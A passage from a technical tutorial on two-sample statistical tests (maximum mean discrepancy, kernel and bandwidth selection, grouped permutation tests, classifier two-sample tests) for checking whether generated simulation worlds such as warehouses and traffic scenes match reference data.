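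Wynne and Duncan also worked out what the designer gains by recording each trajectory more often. They considered two sources whose average curves differ by m(t), with N recorded points per curve. If the noise at each point is independent of the noise at the others, the signal-to-noise ratio that governs the test's power grows with √N. If the noise varies smoothly over time, the ratio settles at

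‖m‖² / (2 √(‖C‖² + ‖C^½ m‖²)),

where C describes how the noise at different times is correlated. N no longer appears. The proof covers Gaussian noise and a simplified version of the test, but the reason is general. A robot's speed now is nearly its speed a twentieth of a second ago, so recording both adds little.

Even a test on whole trajectories can miss a difference in when information becomes available. *Higher Order Kernel Mean Embeddings to Capture Filtrations of Stochastic Processes* (Salvi, Lemercier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two processes whose paths look nearly identical. In one, a tiny early movement determines how the path will end. In the other, the ending stays random until the last moment. With 500 paths from each, the standard kernel test could not distinguish the processes, but a version that compared the predictions one could make at each moment from the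 path so far did distinguish them.

This difference can be large for an agent. Suppose a generator always draws a barely visible shadow before a person comes round the corner, but real warehouses have no such cue. A robot that learns to rely on the shadow will fail in a real warehouse, though the two sets of videos look nearly the same. The more sensitive test is harder to run because it has to estimate those predictions from the sampled paths.

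### Tests for distributions over distributions

Bellot and van der Schaar (2019), in *Application of Kernel Hypothesis Testing on Set-valued Data*, give a test for data with these two levels. Each example is a set of observations, such as one patient's measurements. Each set comes from its own hidden distribution, and those distributions come from a *meta-distribution*. The null hypothesis is that the two samples have the same meta-distribution. The test has four steps when applied to worlds.

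1. Record several rollouts in each world, and turn each rollout into a list of numbers.
2. Average the lists within each world, after a transformation that preserves the shape of the distribution as well as its mean.
3. Score the similarity of every pair of worlds from these averages, and combine the scores into one statistic.
4. Shuffle the sample labels between worlds, and recompute the statistic each time.

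In simulations with 500 time series, each observed between 5 and 50 times, the test had up to twice the power of the strongest competing tests, and its false alarm rate stayed near the 5% level. Bellot and van der Schaar also applied it to weather records, treating each month's measurements from about 250 places as one set. For Europe, the test gave a p-value of 0.0002 for a difference between 1979–1999 and 1999–2019, but 0.21 with data from London and Paris alone. The p-value of 0.0002 may be too small, because successive months are not independent.

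Bellot and van der Schaar weight each set in proportion to its number of observations, because a larger set gives a more precise estimate of its distribution. If each set is a world and rollouts end when the robot crashes, dangerous worlds will contribute fewer observations and so count for less. The designer should record the same number of rollouts per world in both samples. With 50 rollouts in each reference world and five in each generated one, the averages for the generated worlds would be noisier, and the test could reject even if the worlds were the same.

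### How much information related worlds carry

One minute of video at 24 frames per second contains 1,440 frames, so 200 one-minute worlds give 288,000 frames, but the sample size is at most 200. The unit of sampling is whatever the designer drew independently, which is the world if each has its own prompt, or the prompt if she made several worlds from each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) discusses the same problem for tests of language models, where several questions may refer to one passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, resamples whole groups when it computes uncertainty, and Duan and colleagues resample whole episodes.

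Suppose the designer writes K prompts and generates m worlds from each. Let σ² be the variance of some measurement across worlds, and let ρ be the correlation between two worlds from the same prompt. The variance of the overall average is then

σ² / (Km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The grouping multiplies the variance by the factor in brackets. Dividing the number of worlds by this factor gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent worlds that would be equally informative. With 100 prompts, ten worlds per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182.

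| Worlds per prompt | Total worlds from 100 prompts | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 |

However many worlds she makes from these prompts, they carry no more information than K/ρ = 200 independent worlds. A thousand prompts with one world each would give her 1,000 independent worlds. If both samples have ten worlds per prompt and she ignores the grouping, the false alarm rate is about 40%, as it was with the floor plans.

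The correlation ρ depends on which attribute she measures. If the prompt fixes whether it is night, ρ is 1 and the 1,000 worlds count as only 100 independent samples. If the position of the pallets depends only on the random seed, ρ is 0 and they count as 1,000. She can estimate ρ by comparing the variation between prompts with the variation within them. The formula applies to averages and proportions, so it is only a rough guide for more complicated statistics.

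### Shuffling whole groups

A permutation test can account for the grouping without estimating ρ. It also avoids the large-sample approximation behind the usual corrected standard errors, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for small datasets. For 100 reference prompts and 100 different generated prompts, with ten worlds per prompt, the designer proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the statistic from all 2,000 worlds.
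2. Pool the 200 prompts, keeping the ten worlds of each together.
3. Deal the prompts at random into two new groups of 100, so that all the worlds from a prompt move with it.
4. Recompute the statistic, repeat many times, and calculate the p-value as in the ordinary permutation test.

If the worlds within a group have an order, such as successive days, shuffling has to preserve it, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* specifies. Groups should also be the same size. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) allows swaps only between groups of equal size, and notes that this may leave few possible shuffles. The designer can avoid this problem by generating the same number of worlds from every prompt.

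The number of prompts limits how small the p-value can be. Three prompts per sample are too few, just as three single worlds would be, even if each prompt has a thousand worlds.

If both samples come from the same prompts, for example when she compares an old generator with a new one, she can shuffle within each prompt, as with the day and night shifts. This removes the variation between prompts from the comparison. Sometimes the samples share only some prompts, so the data have both kinds of structure. *Multi-level block permutation* describes how to combine shuffles within groups with shuffles of whole groups, and finds that the combination can have more power than either kind alone.

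Sometimes related worlds form no natural groups, as in a simulated computer whose state builds up day by day. The designer can then cut the sequence into blocks and shuffle the blocks. *A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns* (2025) does the equivalent with blocks of neighbouring places on a map. The blocks have to be long enough that each depends little on the one before it. Some dependence remains at the edges, so the false alarm rate is only approximately correct.

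## Maximum mean discrepancy

A permutation test needs a statistic that grows as the two samples become more different. For one yes-or-no attribute, the difference between the two samples' proportions is enough. When each world is described by several hundred numbers, the samples can differ in far more ways than one proportion can capture. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a statistic for this case, and to compute it the designer needs only a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two worlds are.

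### The function whose average differs most

We can compare P and Q by choosing a function f of a world, such as the width of its main aisle, and comparing its average under each distribution. If the averages differ, so do P and Q, but if they agree, another function may still have different averages. We therefore look for the function whose averages differ most. If f must equal 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere, the largest difference is the total variation distance.

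With samples, a search over all such functions is useless. We could always pick the f that equals 1 on the 200 reference worlds and 0 on everything else, and its averages would differ by 1 even if P = Q. MMD avoids this by allowing only functions that change little between worlds the kernel scores as similar. These are sums of the form f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, zᵢ), for any worlds zᵢ and weights aᵢ, and limits of such sums. Their size also has a cap, ΣΣ aᵢaⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ 1. Then

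MMD(P, Q) = max [E f(X) − E f(Y)],

where X is a world from P, Y is a world from Q, E is the average, and the maximum runs over the allowed functions.

The function that attains the maximum is the *witness function*. Apart from its scale, it is

w(x) = E k(x, X) − E k(x, Y),

the average similarity of x to intended worlds minus its average similarity to generated ones. It tends to be high for worlds the generator makes too rarely and low for worlds it makes too often. If we work out the gap between the averages of w under P and under Q, we get E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y), where X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws. The squared size of w is the same number. Dividing w by its size to meet the cap therefore leaves a gap equal to the square root of that number, so

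MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

In words, MMD² is the average similarity within each source, added together, minus twice the average similarity between the sources.

### The warehouse by hand

Suppose the designer records only whether there is a person in the aisle, and uses the kernel that is 1 when two worlds match and 0 when they don't. Under P, 20% of worlds have a person, so two intended worlds match with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Two generated worlds match with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. An intended and a generated world match with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. So

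MMD² = 0.68 + 0.82 − 2(0.74) = 0.02,

and MMD is about 0.14. The sum of the squared differences in proportions gives the same answer, (0.20 − 0.10)² + (0.80 − 0.90)² = 0.02. This always holds for the matching kernel.

Because of the squaring, MMD gives little weight to many small errors. If a generator gets the frequencies of 20 kinds of world wrong by one percentage point each, the total variation distance is again 0.10, but MMD² is only 20 × 0.01² = 0.002.

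With samples of n reference worlds and m generated worlds, the usual estimate is

MMD²ᵤ = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / [n(n − 1)] + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / [m(m − 1)] − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (nm).

The first two sums leave out i = j because every world matches itself, which would inflate the similarity within each sample. This makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that it averages to the true MMD² over many repeated samples. In the earlier example, 38 of 200 reference worlds and 21 of 200 generated worlds had a person, so the estimate is 0.6907 + 0.8111 − 2(0.7449) = 0.012. When the true MMD² is small, the estimate sometimes falls below zero. For example, it would be −0.0026 if each sample had 30 worlds with a person.

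### The test step by step

1. Turn every world into its representation.
2. Compute the kernel for every pair of worlds. With 400 worlds there are 79,800 pairs.
3. Combine the values into MMD²ᵤ.
4. Run the usual permutation test on MMD²ᵤ, combining the same stored values again for each shuffle.

For the warehouse, about 24 shuffles in 1,000 reach 0.012, the same number as in the earlier test on the two shares. The two tests are equivalent because, with the total number of people fixed, this MMD rises and falls with the gap between the shares.

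If the designer made several worlds from each prompt, the shuffle must keep worlds from the same prompt together, as before. These worlds tend to resemble each other, which raises the similarity within the sample and biases the estimate even when P = Q. She can remove this bias by leaving pairs from the same prompt out of the sums.

The test works on worlds represented as videos, trajectories, graphs or prompts, as well as lists of numbers, given a suitable kernel.

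### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

Suppose the representation is the aisle width in metres and the kernel is k(x, y) = xy. MMD is then the difference between the average widths. If every real aisle is 3 m wide, while half the generated aisles are 2 m and half are 4 m, MMD is zero even though no generated aisle is 3 m wide.

A kernel is *characteristic* if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Many common kernels are characteristic, and *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) lists the Gaussian, inverse multiquadric and Matérn kernels among them. With such a kernel and enough independent worlds, the test will detect any fixed difference between the representations. It still can't detect a difference that the representation omits, and it may need far more worlds than the designer has.

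### How the bandwidth changes what a test can find

The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two representations. The *bandwidth* σ sets how far apart two worlds can be and still count as similar. Suppose real aisle widths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. The table gives the true MMD² for two faulty generators.

| Fault in the generator | Bandwidth 1 m | Bandwidth 0.1 m |
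|---|---|---|
| Rounds every width to the nearest 0.5 m | 0.00002 | 0.07 |
| Makes every aisle 0.3 m too wide | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate by chance, 200 worlds per sample | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The test cannot distinguish the rounding from noise with the wide bandwidth. The narrow bandwidth makes the rounding obvious but leaves the test little chance of detecting that the aisles are too wide. Both kernels are characteristic, so the guarantee does not help her choose between them.

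The most common choice is the *median heuristic*, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of worlds in the pooled sample. In this example, σ would be about 1 m. The bandwidth depends only on the pooled sample, which shuffling the labels doesn't change, so the permutation test stays valid. If the representation mixes units, such as metres and numbers of pallets, one attribute can dominate the distance. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) deals with this by giving each coordinate its own median.

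The heuristic has little theory behind it. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023) point out in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* that it does badly when the distributions differ at a scale far from the typical distance between points, as they do with the rounded aisles.

### Learning the kernel from part of the data

Trying many bandwidths and keeping the one that shows the largest difference invalidates the test unless the designer repeats the search inside every shuffle. With ten unrelated kernels, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) includes the uncorrected search in its comparisons under the name "naive".

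The simplest remedy is to choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest. In 2017, Sutherland and colleagues proposed using the first part to pick the kernel that should give the test the most power. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, proved that, given enough data, this procedure finds the best of the available kernels. With n worlds in each sample, the power is approximately

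Φ(√n × MMD² / s − r / (√n × s)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the rejection threshold for n × MMD²ᵤ, and s measures how noisy the estimate is when P and Q differ. For large n the first term dominates, so the best kernel is roughly the one with the largest ratio MMD²/s. Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake, because multiplying every kernel value by 100 also multiplies MMD² by 100 and leaves the test unchanged.

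This criterion can select a bandwidth, but Liu and colleagues also used it to train a neural network. Their *deep kernel* is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

where φ is the network, κ and q are simple kernels such as the Gaussian, and ε is a small positive number. The network learns which features separate the samples. The ε term keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network ignores something.

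A deep kernel helps when P and Q differ in different ways across regions of the data. Liu and colleagues built an example with nine clusters of points that have the same centres in P and Q. The clusters are round in P, but each one is stretched in its own way in Q. A Gaussian kernel treats every direction and region alike, and it had less power than the deep kernel even with its bandwidth chosen by the same criterion. A generator could have faults of this kind, for example if it made narrow aisles too cluttered and wide aisles too empty.

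Learning the kernel leaves less data for the test: with 200 worlds per sample, an even split leaves 100. For the warehouse attribute, that would reduce the power from about 80% to about 50%, so the learned kernel has to be much better than a default one to make up for the loss.

### Combining several kernels

Other methods use all the data for the test and spread the risk over several kernels.

MMDAgg runs one test per kernel and rejects if any of them does. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, it makes every test stricter by the same factor, which it finds by simulation. Tests with neighbouring bandwidths tend to raise false alarms together, so the adjustment can be milder than dividing the 5% by the number of kernels. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* ran the method with two separate sets of 1,999 resamples, and with 50 search steps to find the factor.

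MMD-FUSE merges the kernels into one statistic before testing. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) gives its basic form as

FUSE = (1/λ) log [average over kernels of exp(λ × MMD²ₖ)].

The formula gives a value close to the maximum over the kernels when λ is large and close to their average when λ is small. Adding kernels can never lower a plain maximum, even if they are irrelevant. The values also vary in scale across bandwidths, so one version of the method first divides each value by a measure of its kernel's typical size. The permutation test then recomputes the whole formula for each shuffle.

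Chatterjee and Bhattacharya take account of how the kernels overlap. They put the MMD² values for r kernels into a vector v, estimate the covariance matrix Σ that these values would have if P = Q, and compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance*

T = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v.

The combined test puts the kernels on a common scale and avoids counting the same evidence several times. In the paper's simulations, it had more power than tests with a single kernel at the median bandwidth, and more than single kernels whose bandwidths had been tuned on extra data. One experiment compared a mixture of handwritten 1s, 2s and 3s with a mixture of 1s, 2s and 8s, using 100 images from each. A single Gaussian kernel did about as well as the combined test on clean images, but fell behind as noise was added.

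Five kernels were enough for most of the gain in power. With many more, the power levels off and the matrix becomes hard to invert reliably. The choice of kernels also matters. In a later experiment in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025), three bandwidths of one kernel family improved the power, but a Gaussian and a Laplace kernel, both at the median bandwidth, did not.

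For a designer with a few hundred reference worlds, a combination of four or five bandwidths is usually a better starting point than a learned kernel, because it doesn't require splitting the data. However, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, say that MMD suits smooth differences but is liable to miss subtle or localised ones, such as a small excess of one rare kind of world. They compared tests based on several measures of distance and found that none was best in every setting, although at least one did well in most settings.

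### Why power falls in high dimension

Kernel tests can lose power when an embedding contains, say, a thousand numbers and a fault in the generator affects only a few of them. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traced many researchers' earlier belief that the tests coped well with this to two mistakes.

One mistake is to confuse estimating MMD with testing whether it is zero. As the sample grows, the estimate's error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d. But MMD itself can shrink as d grows, so even a small error can be larger than MMD.

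The second mistake was in the simulations. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and Q is the same distribution with a shifted mean. Some experimenters had shifted the mean by 1 in every coordinate, so each new dimension added evidence of a difference, and the power hardly fell. Reddi and colleagues shifted it by 1 in the first coordinate only, which keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q at ½ for every d, so the problem gets no easier as dimensions are added. The power then fell as d grew for every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic gave the best power here, but larger bandwidths did better in a similar experiment with Laplace distributions.

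In this example, the squared distance between two worlds from the same source averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). For two worlds from different sources, it averages 2d + 1. With 1,000 dimensions, the test has to detect an increase in the mean from 2,000 to 2,001, when the standard deviation across pairs is about 89.

The same thing happens to the warehouse designer if her generator makes aisles 0.3 m too wide and her representation also contains measurements that don't differ between P and Q. The table is for independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. It uses the kernel that multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, because the test's power then follows from a known formula. In high dimensions, a Gaussian kernel with a median bandwidth behaves much the same.

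| Numbers in the representation | Power with 200 worlds per sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 8% |

In the last row, the test's power is only slightly above its 5% false alarm rate. Once d is large, the number of worlds needed for a given power grows roughly as √d, so a representation with 100 times as many irrelevant numbers needs about ten times as many worlds.

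Real embeddings are less extreme because their coordinates are correlated and often vary along far fewer directions than there are coordinates. A designer who suspects a particular fault should still test a short list of relevant attributes as well as the embedding, and correct for running two tests.

### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of worlds. For 400 worlds the test is trivial to compute, and producing the worlds takes far more computation. With 20,000 worlds in each sample, which is realistic for grid levels or traffic scenes, there are about 800 million pairs, and each shuffle requires summing their kernel values again.

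An early remedy was to divide the samples into blocks and compare worlds only within a block. Song and Chen (2021), in *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels*, timed several fast tests on samples of 10,000 points with 100 dimensions. Their own block test took 0.27 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for an earlier block test. Two tests whose running time grows only in proportion to the sample size took 20 and 55 seconds, because their settings had to be tuned first. But block tests ignore most of the pairs, which can reduce their power.

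Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, use all the worlds but compare each one with only a few of them.

1. Pool the samples and draw ℓ worlds from the pool as *landmarks*, favouring worlds that the others represent poorly.
2. Describe each world by its similarity to every landmark, with a correction for landmarks that resemble one another.
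3. Average these descriptions within each sample. The distance between the two averages approximates MMD.
4. Shuffle the labels and recompute the averages, as in any permutation test.

With 40,000 worlds in total and ℓ = √40,000 = 200, this takes 8 million kernel values instead of 800 million. The landmarks come from the pool because drawing them separately from each sample would undermine the proof that the false alarm rate is exact.

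Chatalic and colleagues tested the method on simulated particle collisions, where the second sample contained a small share of collisions that produce a new particle. On samples small enough to run the exact MMD test, they found no loss of power compared with that test. On larger samples, their test matched one rival approximation and beat another at the same computing time. When both samples came from the same distribution, it falsely detected a difference 4.4% of the time at the 5% level.

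The martingale test of Chatterjee and Ramdas removes the shuffling instead. It takes the worlds in pairs, one from each sample. For each new pair, it estimates the witness function from the earlier pairs only, then measures how much higher the function is on the reference world than on the generated one. If P = Q, the expected difference is zero regardless of the earlier pairs. The average difference divided by an estimate of its standard deviation is then approximately standard normal, so the designer can reject P = Q at the 5% level when this ratio exceeds 1.645.

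This test still compares every pair of worlds, but only once, whereas the ordinary test in the experiments also needed 200 permutations. It had slightly less power than the ordinary test and more than the block tests. The proof does not cover bandwidths chosen by the median heuristic, though these caused no problems in the simulations.

Both methods are for large samples of independent worlds. With a few hundred worlds, the ordinary test is fast enough and has the most power. The martingale test also doesn't shuffle the worlds, so it can't handle related worlds by shuffling them as a group. A designer with ten worlds per prompt would first have to combine each prompt's ten worlds into one observation.

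### MMD scores for generated traffic

Tan, Wong and colleagues (2021) used MMD to evaluate SceneGen, a generator of traffic scenes. Given a road map and the state of a self-driving car, SceneGen adds vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists one at a time to an area of 80 m by 80 m. The researchers compared scenes from SceneGen and five other generators with about 5,000 real scenes.

One traffic study computed separate MMDs for the speeds, classes, sizes and headings of road users. For each attribute, it represented a scene by the distribution of that attribute's values and applied a Gaussian kernel to the total variation distance between two scenes' distributions. A fifth MMD used features from a neural network trained to forecast how traffic will move.

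They also measured how useful the scenes were by generating 250,000 with each method, simulating what a laser scanner would record, training a vehicle detector on the result and testing it on real recordings. The last column gives the detector's average precision, out of 100. The same procedure reached 86.7 with vehicles in their real positions.

| Generator | Network features | Class | Size | Speed | Heading | Detector |
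|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneGen | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 82.4 |
| MetaSim | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 63.3 |
| LayoutVAE | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 76.3 |
| Lane Graph | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 71.7 |
| Probabilistic grammar | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 66.6 |
| Procedural rules | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 63.0 |

Ranking the generators by network features gives the same order as ranking them by detector results, except for MetaSim, which has the second-best feature score but almost the worst detector. The procedural rules are a similar exception for the size and heading scores. A designer who had computed only one of these scores could have chosen badly, but the separate attribute scores at least show where each generator goes wrong. Researchers have since used similar attribute scores for generators that build traffic scenes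 from written descriptions.

### A score is not a test

This table gives distances without thresholds, so it ranks the generators but doesn't show whether a difference of 0.01 between two of them could be due to chance, or what score a perfect generator would get.

In the warehouse example, if 10 of 50 reference worlds and 5 of 50 generated worlds have a person, the estimate of MMD² is 0.010, close to the 0.012 from samples of 200. But about a quarter of shuffles reach 0.010 with the small samples, while only 2.4% reach 0.012 with the large ones, so the small samples give weak evidence of a difference and the large ones give fairly strong evidence.

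A score also depends on the kernel, the representation and the estimator. Tan and colleagues used an estimator that includes each scene's similarity to itself, so even a perfect generator would tend to score above zero, and further above zero with a smaller sample. Scores from two papers are comparable only if all these choices match.

To turn the traffic scores into tests, the researchers would have to account for how they collected the scenes. The 5,015 real scenes they used from a second dataset, Argoverse, came from only 24 drives, and scenes a fraction of a second apart are almost identical. The researchers also generated each scene using the map and car of a real one. A suitable permutation test would therefore swap the labels "real" and "generated" within these matched pairs, and swap all the pairs from a drive together.

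With 5,000 independent scenes, such a test would probably reject the null hypothesis for every generator in the table, since none is perfect. To show that a generator is close enough, the designer must compare the distance with a margin rather than zero, as *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) does with a variant of MMD.

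## Classifier two-sample tests, and agents that can tell the difference

Like a deep kernel, a *classifier two-sample test* (C2ST) learns from the data which features separate the samples, but it doesn't use MMD. The designer trains a classifier to distinguish reference worlds from generated ones, then checks whether it beats chance on held-out worlds, which it can do only by luck if P = Q.

### The procedure and its null distribution

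*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the test in five steps, applied below to 200 reference worlds and 200 generated ones.

1. Label each reference world 0 and each generated world 1.
2. Shuffle the 400 worlds and split them into a training set and a held-out set, for instance of 200 worlds each.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Have the classifier guess the label of each held-out world, and compute its accuracy.
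5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If P = Q, a world contains no clue to its label, so each guess is right with probability ½ whatever the classifier has learned. The number of correct guesses among n held-out worlds then follows a binomial distribution. The accuracy has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 worlds. To reject P = Q at the 5% level, the designer needs at least 113 correct guesses out of 200, or 56.5%.

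The two samples should be the same size. With 900 generated worlds and 100 reference worlds, a classifier that labels every world "generated" is right 90% of the time.

Related worlds must also stay on the same side of the split. If the generator makes ten worlds from each of 20 floor plans and the designer splits the worlds individually, the classifier can memorise the floor plans in training and recognise them in the held-out set. Its accuracy will then be well above ½ even if the generator is perfect. Splitting by floor plan prevents this, but the classifier's predictions for held-out worlds with the same floor plan still tend to be right or wrong together, so the binomial formula does not apply. The designer can shuffle the held-out labels by floor plan instead.

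Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on research papers, using a small network with 20 hidden units to detect that two sets of papers came from different subjects, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning. With between 138 and 394 held-out papers, the test had a power of 1.00 for all five pairs of subjects. The power of the ordinary MMD test ranged from 0.88 to 1.00.

### The best accuracy any classifier can reach

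Suppose the held-out set contains equal numbers of worlds from the two sources. For each kind of world x, the classifier has to commit to one answer, and the best choice is the source in which x is more common. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them.

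In the warehouse example, the best rule is to answer "reference" if there is a person in the aisle and "generated" if there isn't. This is right for 20% of the reference worlds and 90% of the generated ones, so its accuracy is 55%, which matches the formula for a distance of 0.10. Conversely, if a classifier's true accuracy is 60%, the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations is at least 0.20.

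Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the test's power as

Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)],

where ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds ½, n is the number of held-out worlds, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table applies this to a classifier that reaches the ceiling.

| Total variation distance | Best possible accuracy | Held-out worlds for 80% power |
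|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51% | 15,500 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 2,470 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 615 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 150 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 23 |

The warehouse designer therefore needs about 615 held-out worlds, roughly half from each source, in addition to the training worlds. With 200 held-out worlds, even the best classifier would get the required 113 right only about 36% of the time.

A one-sided test that compared the two shares directly would need only about 310 worlds in total. The classifier test needs more because the binomial formula treats the labels as coin tosses. If the designer holds out the same number of worlds from each source, she can shuffle their labels instead of using the formula, without retraining the classifier. About 310 held-out worlds are then enough, because the accuracy of the best rule increases with the difference between the two shares.

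A classifier still needs extra worlds for training, so a designer who already suspects that there are too few people should test for that directly. A classifier is more useful when she doesn't know what differs, especially if the fault is in a combination of attributes. Suppose half of all aisles are narrow and half are cluttered, in both P and Q. In P, clutter is independent of width, but the generator clutters 80% of narrow aisles and 20% of wide ones. Tests on width alone or clutter alone can't detect this difference. The distance between the joint distributions of width and clutter is 0.30, so a good classifier reaches 65% accuracy, and about 67 held-out worlds are enough for the test.

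Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out a trade-off in the split. A flexible classifier can find such combinations but needs more training worlds, which leaves fewer for the test. The designer can compare any number of classifiers within the training set, but trying several on the held-out set and keeping the best invalidates the p-value, as it does with kernels.

### A weak classifier misses real differences

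Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each attribute, so in the cluttered aisles example it would do no better than chance on average. The designer might then conclude that the generator was sound.

Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, show how easily this happens. They fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data with several clusters. The best possible classifier would tell the two apart with 65% accuracy, but a neural network scored about 50% when it had too few examples or too few hidden units. They warn that anyone who wants a generator to look good can get a low accuracy by putting little effort into the classifier.

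There is a partial check for this. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review for physicists, start from the classifier's estimate C(x) of the probability that x comes from the reference sample. If the classifier is good and the samples are equal in size, then

w(x) = C(x) / (1 − C(x)) ≈ P(x) / Q(x).

Weighting each generated world by w(x) should therefore make the generated sample match the reference sample. In the warehouse, a good classifier gives a weight of 2 to generated worlds with a person and 0.89 to the others, which raises the weighted share of worlds with a person from 10% to the correct 20%. A classifier that has learned nothing gives every world a weight of 1, and the share stays at 10%. A visible mismatch after weighting shows that the classifier is unreliable. Agreement on single attributes does not show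 that it has learned the combinations. (The weights can also help to find the worlds that differ.)

### Ranking worlds instead of counting correct guesses

A classifier can learn something useful and still fail the ordinary test. Suppose it gives a 48% probability of "reference" to worlds with a person and 45% to worlds without one. Every score is below 50%, so it labels every world "generated" and is right exactly half the time, even though its scores put the worlds in the right order.

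*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) uses the order of the classifier's scores instead of its accuracy. It ranks each held-out generated world by U, the share of held-out reference worlds with a lower score, breaking ties at random. If P = Q, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the classifier has learned to tell the two kinds of world apart, generated worlds tend to rank low. With many reference worlds, the average of U is 1 − AUC, where the *AUC* is the probability that a random reference world scores higher than a random generated one. For the best possible classifier, the AUC is at least ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

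The test has two versions. The *uniform* version draws a fresh set of reference worlds for every generated world, then checks whether the values of U are spread evenly. Its false alarm rate is exact at any sample size. The *multiple* version ranks all the generated worlds against one shared reference set, averages U, and corrects for the resulting dependence. It needs no more data than an ordinary C2ST, but its false alarm rate is exact only in the limit of large samples. The uniform version suits a designer whose P is a simulator she can run at will. If she has a fixed set of real warehouses, she will usually have to use the multiple version.

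Bansal and colleagues also prove that the ranks degrade slowly as the classifier gets worse. Let ε be the typical error in the classifier's estimate of P(x)/Q(x). Under mild conditions and with enough reference worlds, the average of U rises by at most a constant times ε^(2/3) above its value with a perfect classifier.

They tested this on an astronomy problem in which a generative model reconstructs galaxy images from distorted observations. They added a bias of adjustable strength to the model and weakened the classifier by blending its parameters with those of a random network. The table shows how often each test, including the kernel test MMD-FUSE, rejected the null hypothesis in 50 trials.

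| Situation | C2ST | Conformal, multiple | Conformal, uniform | MMD-FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (false alarms) | 2% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Bias 0.6 | 28% | 50% | 66% | 14% |
| Bias 0.7 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 18% |
| Full bias, classifier 80% random | 40% | 74% | 86% | – |
| Full bias, classifier 90% random | 14% | 30% | 16% | – |
| Full bias, classifier 95% random | 6% | 16% | 2% | – |

The uniform version used 50 reference draws for each generated one, which explains part of its lead. The multiple version lacked this advantage and still beat the ordinary test in every row with a bias. With 50 trials, the results are uncertain by up to seven points either way, so the small differences in the last row could be due to chance.

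Ranking cannot help if the order is uninformative. In a simpler example with two overlapping bell curves, Bansal and colleagues rotated the classifier's boundary until it was perpendicular to the correct one. The power of their test fell to 5%, its false alarm rate.

### A strong classifier finds differences that don't matter

A better classifier is not always more useful. If every generated shelf flickers faintly and no real shelf does, a strong classifier will reach 100% accuracy, and it can do so using the flicker alone. The designer then learns that the samples differ, but not whether the generated aisles have too few people.

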